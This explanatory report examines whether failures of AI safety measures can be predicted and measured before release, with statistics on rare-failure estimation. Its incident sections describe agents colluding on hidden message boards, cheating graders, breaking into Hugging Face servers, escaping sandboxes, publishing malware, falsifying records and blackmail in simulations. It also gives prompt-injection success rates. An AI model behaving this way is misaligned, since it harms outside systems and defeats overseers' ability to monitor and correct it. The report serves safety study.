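# Can failures of AI safety measures be predicted and quantified before release?

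## What it means to predict a failure

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks for users. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers add safety measures and test the systems before release, but the public then uses them in far more ways than any test can imitate. Predicting failures means estimating, from evidence available before release, how the safety measures will fail afterwards and how often.

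A safety measure is anything a developer adds to an AI system or its surroundings to prevent harmful behaviour or limit its effects. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it, and blocks, for instance, a reply that contains working malware. Monitoring covers longer stretches of use, so a company that notices forty versions of the same forbidden question from one account can close that account. Access limits restrict who may use a model or what the model can reach. A developer might offer its strongest hacking model only to vetted security firms, or run an AI agent (a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) on a computer with no internet connection. The developer can also require a person's approval for some actions,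 such as sending money. Bengio and colleagues review all of these methods and conclude that no combination of them is perfectly reliable.

### From failure to harm

A safety measure fails when it does not do what its developer intended, whether or not harm follows. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes an example. ChatGPT may correctly point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but its answers are less reliable in long conversations, where parts of its safety training can degrade.

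Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones. In Anthropic's coding tests on cyber-related requests, its model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A developer can therefore lower one failure rate while raising another, so anyone forecasting failures has to specify whether they mean missed attacks or needless refusals.

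A failure causes harm only if several further steps follow, and any of them can be prevented. Suppose a model's trained refusal fails and the model writes out steps for breaking into a company's network. If a filter then blocks the answer, a failure has occurred but the user never sees the result. If the answer gets through, the failure has become an incident, roughly in the sense used by incident-reporting schemes, which define an incident as a case in which an AI system failed, or someone misused it, in a potentially harmful way. Harm follows only if the user tries the steps and the company's own defences do not stop him. A failure rate alone is therefore not a measure of risk. Product-safety standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts this definition for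 AI. Severity therefore has to be estimated separately.

### Rates and their units

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, measured in a stated unit such as conversations, attempts or tasks. A rate without a unit is meaningless, because the same events give very different rates in different units. For example, heise online's article *ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A safety measure has to work in these cases, and they are seven times as common per user as per message.

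OpenAI had just retrained the model to handle such conversations better. On psychosis-related test prompts, the share of answers that followed the company's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If the remaining 8 percent also applied to real messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the failure rate could correctly be stated as 8 per 100 test prompts or as 8 per million messages of all kinds. The summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a cut of 65 to 80 percent in responses that fall short, a relative reduction that doesn't give the failure rate. A cut of 80 percent could be a drop from 50 to 10 failures per hundred responses or per million.

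Failures under deliberate attack are usually measured per attempt. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single very strong attack got past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, these rates would be 38 percent (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99 percent (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The shortfall at a hundred attempts suggests that some targets fail early and others resist however often the attacker tries. The hundred-attempt rate therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate alone.

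The later Claude Opus 5 did much better on the benchmark quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), with attacks succeeding 0.2 percent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The failure rate for the same safeguard still differs tenfold depending on how many attempts are counted. A failure rate must also specify the setting. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a constrained coding environment but succeeded on 17.8 percent of single attempts in a graphical interface without safeguards.

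For agents, a small failure rate per step can add up to a large failure rate per task. If each step had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of an unwanted action, a 500-step task would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one. OpenAI encountered a version of this problem while using a model internally for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the persistence of such models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

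A badly chosen unit can also hide failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) estimated failure rates for OpenAI's models with graders that labelled only the final response in each conversation, so its unit is in effect the response. But signs of danger can be spread across many messages that each look ordinary, as OpenAI noted in its work on self-harm. A model could fail to detect these signs over a whole conversation even though each of its responses is acceptable on its own.

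### Kind, rate, and time and place

A road authority can predict what kinds of accidents will happen next year, such as rear-end collisions in queues, cars leaving the road on icy bends, and drivers turning across the path of a cyclist. It can also estimate from past years how many of each to expect, but it cannot predict exactly who will crash, where and when.

A forecast of AI failure can be right about the kind of failure, its rate, or the time and place of a particular failure, and being right about one does not guarantee being right about the others. A tester who finds a phrasing that defeats a trained refusal has shown that a kind of failure is possible, but has learned almost nothing about how many users will type that phrasing.

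The rate, in turn, can be accurate while every individual failure remains a surprise. Take a rate of 10 failures in 100,000 messages and a day with 10 million messages. The expected number of failures is 1,000, and if they occur independently the actual count will usually lie between about 940 and 1,060. Which thousand conversations they will be, nobody can tell. (Independence matters here. One shared cause, such as a faulty update, can produce thousands of failures at once and make the total unpredictable too.)

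If a developer can predict what kind of failure will happen, it can write a test or a filter for it. Predicting how often failures will happen helps it decide whether to release the model and how many human reviewers to hire. Predicting when and where a failure will happen would let it intervene in a particular conversation before it went wrong. Companies instead rely on monitoring, which works only once the conversation has started.

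OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company checks its forecasts. The researchers ask whether their list missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether the known kinds became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. They do not try to predict individual failures.

### Tendencies and adversaries

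A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Capability tests are useful mainly for ruling out kinds of failure. For example, a model that cannot write a working cyberattack cannot give one to a user. Estimating how often a model will fail requires measuring its propensity, which can only be done by observing its behavior in many situations where it could have acted differently.

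Misalignment concerns a model's propensities. In the narrow sense, it is behaviour, or computation that could lead to behaviour, that the developer did not intend and would object to, excluding honest mistakes. Some writers use the term more broadly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* applies it even to a model that misses the context and advises someone to walk to a car wash. A misalignment rate in this broad sense would mostly measure ordinary competence.

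Failures also differ in whether anyone is looking for them. Some happen by chance, when an ordinary user phrases an ordinary question in a way that draws a bad answer. Their frequency depends on the model and on what people ask, and past use is a fair guide to it. An attacker, by contrast, searches for phrasing that works and uses it again. VentureBeat reported that Gray Swan's automated attack tool, which adapts to the model's defences, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03 percent of single attempts without additional safeguards and on 2.09 percent with them. Those rates are specific to one attacker and one set of safeguards. Attackers look for new weaknesses when old ones are fixed, and a stronger attacker would produce a different rate from the same safeguards.

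The model may also adapt. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". If a model has this ability and behaves better in tests than in real use, more tests of the same kind will not correct the estimate.

### The inference from test to use

Deployment is the real use of a model, whether by the public or inside the company that built it, and it consists of many sorts of situation. The failure rate in deployment is R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each w is the share of use that one sort of situation makes up and each p is the chance of failure in that situation. Before release nobody can observe these values for the new model. Testers substitute the shares and chances in their tests, and the step from the measured rate to the real one rests on four premises:

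1. The tested situations resemble the real ones, in their proportions as well as their content.
2. The model behaves the same in both.
3. The grader, the person or model that labels each output as a failure or not, is accurate.
4. Conditions stay the same after release.

A hypothetical case shows how much the mix of short and long conversations can affect a prediction. Suppose that a safeguard fails in 1 of 10,000 short conversations and in 1 of 100 long ones, and that long conversations make up 1 percent of the tests but 10 percent of real use. The tests will predict about 2 failures in 10,000 conversations, and the company will see about 11. The prediction is too low only because the tests included too small a share of long conversations. The model behaved the same way throughout, the grader made no mistakes and nothing changed after release.

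Researchers dispute each of these premises. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) attributes at least some of the gap between research results and operational performance to unrealistic test scenarios. OpenAI's forecasts depend on the inference, but the company acknowledges that models can recognise many tests, that it relies on the model's written reasoning staying legible to detect some misbehaviour, and that people may use a new model differently from the old one.

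### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Tests often overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Bengio and colleagues consider current methods unreliable for measuring both capabilities and propensities.

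Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by using a shortcut. In some experiments, models have also performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models can also score well on benchmarks and still behave badly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models given extra training to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report takes this to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. The example seems to show less than that, because the researchers found the errors in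 their own study, so a suitable test existed outside the usual benchmarks. Another of the report's examples supports the claim better because it comes from real use in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 interactions.

Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. But an assurance is stronger than an estimate, and a developer may be able to estimate how often a failure will occur, with a known margin of error, long before it can guarantee that the rate will stay below a given limit. Their review covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out OpenAI's attempts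 in 2026 to check predicted rates against real ones.

They are most sceptical about foreseeing the kinds of failure, and hold that pre-release testing cannot anticipate them all because the possible uses are too diverse. Researchers have shown, for example, that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. Now that this trick is public, any developer can add it to its tests. How much such additions help depends on how many of the failures after release are of kinds already recorded.

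## Which failures recur, and which of the 2026 incidents were foreseen

Most of the serious failures that AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 were of kinds already documented. Four kinds recur in the developers' accounts: safety training that does not carry over to a new setting, pursuit of a test score at the expense of the intended task, a safeguard that does not run everywhere, and a test environment with an opening its operators did not know about. A single incident can combine several kinds.

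### Four recurring kinds of failure

A developer can train a model in only a limited range of situations, and what the model learns there may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to work together through its own collaboration tool. In July 2026, agents working on separate tasks found an unofficial way to exchange messages, which put them outside the situations typical of their training, according to OpenAI's technical report on what followed. The company later found that its training had also, in rare cases, rewarded models for improvising such channels.

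Instructions can also lose their effect during a task. Anthropic replayed part of a hacking exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had gone on to attack outside systems, and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

Developers train models partly by rewarding them when a program or another model judges that they have completed a task. A model may learn to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR (2026), an outside evaluator of advanced models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR was estimating the length of the tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they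 take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs of its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in at least some runs.

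A safeguard can pass all its tests and still do nothing because someone forgot to turn it on. This happened at Xbow, a company whose AI agents test clients' systems for security holes. Axios reports that Xbow left its guardrails off during a lab test, and that an agent then broke into a system, stole credentials and began exploring the target's Slack workspace.

Developers test dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. They often disable other safeguards there so that the results show everything the model can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a search through transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems.

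### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether an agent can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that protect its products. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

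Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for information about the program that scored their test, so that they could fool it. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the case.

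The closest published forecast came from METR, which had studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. The July message board came close to that description. For days the agents pursued joint projects that OpenAI had not assigned, and the company detected the suspicious activity only on 19 July. METR largely predicted the kind of failure, but its conclusion did not give a rate.

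On 9 July, two days before the break-in, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's tests and their results. The card correctly warned that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Part of the evidence came from having the new model answer real conversations recorded with its predecessor, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

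The card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets alone. The attack on Hugging Face does not strictly contradict this, because another model carried out most of it. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to Sol, so the finding was falsely reassuring about what OpenAI was running internally. The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Testing one agent at a time would therefore understate what such a group can do.

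Nobody had published a rate for failures like this one, and the cheating rates would not have predicted it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6 percent of them, which is similar to the rate of ordinary cheating. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. The runs were not independent, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

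OpenAI's staff had more specific signs than any outsider:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in shared software. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour at around that time.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
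- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared software. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the messages were. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to notice some signs and to act on others.

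Two further gaps help explain the miss. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so checking whether tasks were solvable would have removed much of the pressure to cheat. OpenAI also searched its training records for this behaviour only after the incident. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that agents in one run had increasingly probed the systems around them.

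Measurements of the released product would have given little warning of the attack. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterward, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. An estimate made under those conditions could therefore understate the tendency in the company's own tests by a factor of a hundred.

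### Anthropic's models in other organisations' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later added a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while describing its surroundings as a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database.

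Anthropic identifies two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuing tasks. Its system cards had described milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5 had justified taking part in price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as more severe examples of known faults.

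Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of that severity. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and also gave mixed signs of whether it was real. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

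How common the failure was depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents, comprising six runs, or about 4 in 100,000. A wider search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as severe except the fourth incident. That brought the total to seven runs, or about 1.5 in 100 million. Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

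The 82 percent applies to only one kind of situation, and is probably too high even for that, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know what share of real use such situations make up, so the simulation cannot predict how many incidents newer models will cause. It can still show that they behave better than Mythos 5 under the same provocation.

### Biological-weapons filters that did not run

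In another failure, which required no misbehaviour by a model, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. These filters are classifiers that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025, but they did not run on the contractor platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

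A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never saw the unfiltered traffic, and nobody could find the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had also not treated the platforms as a possible source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, and has since corrected the rating it gave there.

Better tests of the classifiers would not have found the gap. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of the dangerous requests it checks, and 2 percent of all dangerous requests arrive by a route it does not cover. The overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1 percent + 2 percent, or about 3 percent. That is about three times the rate measured in tests, and most of it comes from the route the tests left out. To estimate a safeguard's failure rate, a developer needs a list of every route to the model as well as the filter's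 measured miss rate.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but most came from the company's own teams or from people the company had asked to carry out test attacks. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the test attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations, some possibly from the test attacks, could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

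The incident was harmless partly by luck, because many of the vendors that supplied the contractors could not have screened out a malicious applicant. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the blocking filters. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps it did not know about had become more likely.

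### A problem caught during training

Anthropic detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat, known as reward hacking, only late in training, so it built tools to look for such behaviour in later models. In February 2026, staff noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

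By spring, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks. At OpenAI, similar behaviour grew during training and was discovered only after the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies knew this kind of failure well, but only Anthropic is on record as catching it in time to undo the training.

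The table sets the four cases against what assessors knew beforehand.

| Case | Earlier warning | Kind foreseen? | Rate foreseen? | Time and place foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | METR's finding on rogue deployments; signals inside OpenAI from May | Largely, but not cooperation among hundreds of agents | No | No, though an alarm came two weeks earlier |
| Anthropic's models in outside systems | Milder behaviour in system cards | Yes, but not its severity | No | No; one case stayed hidden for about seven months |
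| Biological-weapons filters | None in the February Risk Report | No | No | No; the gap lasted 11 months |
| Reward hacking in Mythos Preview | Similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Yes | No published forecast | No, but staff caught it within days |

### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, it is easy to pick out the few warnings that fit it and forget the many that led nowhere. If a model tries to cheat in one test run in eight, another report of cheating hardly helps predict which model will attack a company, or when. AISI also published its figures on 21 July, more than a week after the attack. A warning deserves credit if it came before the event and was specific enough to change a decision.

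Some of the warnings in these cases came too late. Anthropic cites Mythos Preview's search for credentials as an earlier sign of recklessness, but that model was still in training in February 2026, after the January incident. Other evidence looks like a warning now but was weak at the time. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers the choice a mistake.

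METR's post of 26 June gave grounds for both reassurance and concern. METR found the model's open cheating reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But METR also reported that the model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence, and warned that future models with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. According to OpenAI's later account, agents gained administrator access to the shared software on the day the post was published.

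*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) describes five things that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had wrong when she began. She expected that a few agents had broken out separately, or that a single agent had started several others. She also assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, and she did not anticipate the volume of messages, the agents' willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or their efforts to falsify their own records. Since an expert who had read OpenAI's first announcement could still misjudge the attack in these ways, it is hard to fault earlier assessors for not describing it in advance.

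The signals inside OpenAI are better evidence that the attack could have been predicted. They came before it, two of them concerned the same test, and staff had to decide at the time whether to let that test continue. The responders on 27 June may have thought it normal for agents in a hacking test to scan the network, but by 5 July they had evidence of a serious compromise. OpenAI could reasonably have predicted another escape attempt within weeks if the tests resumed, though not that Hugging Face would be the victim. Its report mentions agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, in unrelated work, but that detail stands out only because of the later attack.

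Researchers can guard against hindsight bias by recording their warnings before incidents occur. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures provoked in simulated workplaces: covert changes to code, help with fraud, mislabelling of transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. Anyone can check later which of these have occurred in real use. The previous year's study included models that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Since then, a real agent has published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its code, to make him change his mind. The earlier warning was partly right, since the agent used coercion, but over a much smaller matter.

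These studies forecast which kinds of failure will occur, but not how often. In the sabotage scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may partly explain the difference. They caution against using the figures to rank models.

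### Failures that leave no incident

A study of incidents can also make assessors look worse than they are, because a failure that they foresee and developers prevent never becomes an incident. Suppose assessors foresee 90 of 100 potential failures, and developers prevent 80 of those 90. The other 20 failures become incidents, and assessors foresaw 10 of them. Someone who studies only the incidents would conclude that assessors foresee 50 percent of failures rather than 90 percent.

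Anthropic suspects that its work on removing faulty training environments prevented more severe incidents, and it has some experimental evidence for this. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version attacked in 38 percent of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26 to 52 percent. None of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison attacked. The experiment makes Anthropic's suspicion plausible, but the simulated attack was deliberately easy and no real system was at stake, so it cannot show how many incidents the work prevented.

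Undetected failures distort the count in the opposite direction. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and the contractor platforms kept no record that their filters were off. People tend to look for trouble where they already expect it, so hidden failures are probably less likely to have been foreseen. Leaving them out makes assessors look better at foreseeing failures than they are. Nobody knows which distortion is larger.

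Developers can reduce both by recording near misses. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. If the company keeps those alerts, it can count the escapes it prevented and compare them with the kinds its assessors expected.

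## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will almost certainly not appear in a test of 100,000, but it will occur about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion. A test with no failures only gives a developer an upper limit on how common such failures are. To estimate the rate, the developer has to extrapolate from inputs that came close to causing a failure, or make failures more common in the test and correct for that afterwards.

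### What a clean test proves

Suppose a safety measure fails in a share p of conversations, and a tester tries n conversations drawn independently from real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, they can reject any p that would make that result less than 5 percent likely. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper bound the rule of three.

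A test of 1 million conversations without a failure is therefore still consistent with a rate as high as 3 per million, or about 3,000 failures in 1 billion conversations. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. One failure in the same test would raise the limit to only about 4.7 per million.

The bound gets worse if the trials are not independent. A developer who samples 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has a million conversations. But if a few prompts nearly always cause a failure and the rest never do, the test has effectively examined only 1,000 cases, and the bound is 3 per thousand. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. OpenAI's method of replaying recorded conversations with a new model likewise cannot measure failures much rarer than 1 in N, where N is the number of conversations replayed.

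### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure of a flight-critical system should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000 of them.

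Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate. They also rejected the workaround of running several separately written programs and taking a vote among their outputs. Multiplying the programs' failure rates gives a very low combined rate, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly.

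Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a system work for t hours without a failure should give it only about even odds of working for another t hours. By the same reasoning, if every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, then after a million conversations without a failure, the chance that the next billion will also have none is about 1 in 1,000. Much greater confidence than that must come from something other than the test.

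Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run many copies at once. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million conversations, which a large company can afford, but showing that it is below 1 in a billion takes 3 billion, and someone has to grade them all. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a test that large would be comparable to a day or so of real use.

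### What repeated sampling reveals

A tester can learn more from each input by running it many times. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows a specified unwanted behaviour.

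Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each question, 74 percent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached only 63.9 percent, a difference that the single-answer test did not show. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

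Grading errors matter a great deal at this scale. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63 percent of questions would appear to have produced a harmful one, even with a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader made such mistakes much less often, at least on Olmo's answers. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in a million still requires either a grader with a false alarm rate below 1 in a million or a person who checks every alarm.

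### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Elicitation probabilities show how close each input came to causing a failure, even if no failure occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to predict how bad the worst input will be among many more inputs than the developer has tested. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set of queries from the same source as the real ones, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
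2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability of each, meaning the share of all queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Plot the logarithm of the survival probability against the score and fit a straight line to the ten points.
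5. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1 in n, read off the score there and convert it back into a probability.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the top 1-in-100 input has p = 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 input has p = 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold step in rarity multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If the score follows a straight line, every further tenfold step does the same. The next values are then 5.18 and 3.89, which put p near 0.006 for the top 1-in-10,000 input and near 0.02 for the top 1-in-100,000 input. A developer who never saw an input with more than a 0.1 percent chance of failure would therefore expect 100,000 inputs to include one with about a 2 percent chance.

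The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the top 1-in-1,000 input had p = 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 input would fall from 0.02 to under 0.006. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate things such as the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a value is close to a straight line when the value is high. Jones and colleagues argue for expecting this family by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, but the analogy is loose, and the main evidence for the line is how well it fits.

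The line gives the worst single input, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one query in a deployment produces the behaviour. That chance can be high even when every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

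In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues studied requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They divided these into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments, then compared each forecast from a small set with what the larger set contained. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For comparison, they made "log-normal" forecasts, which fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

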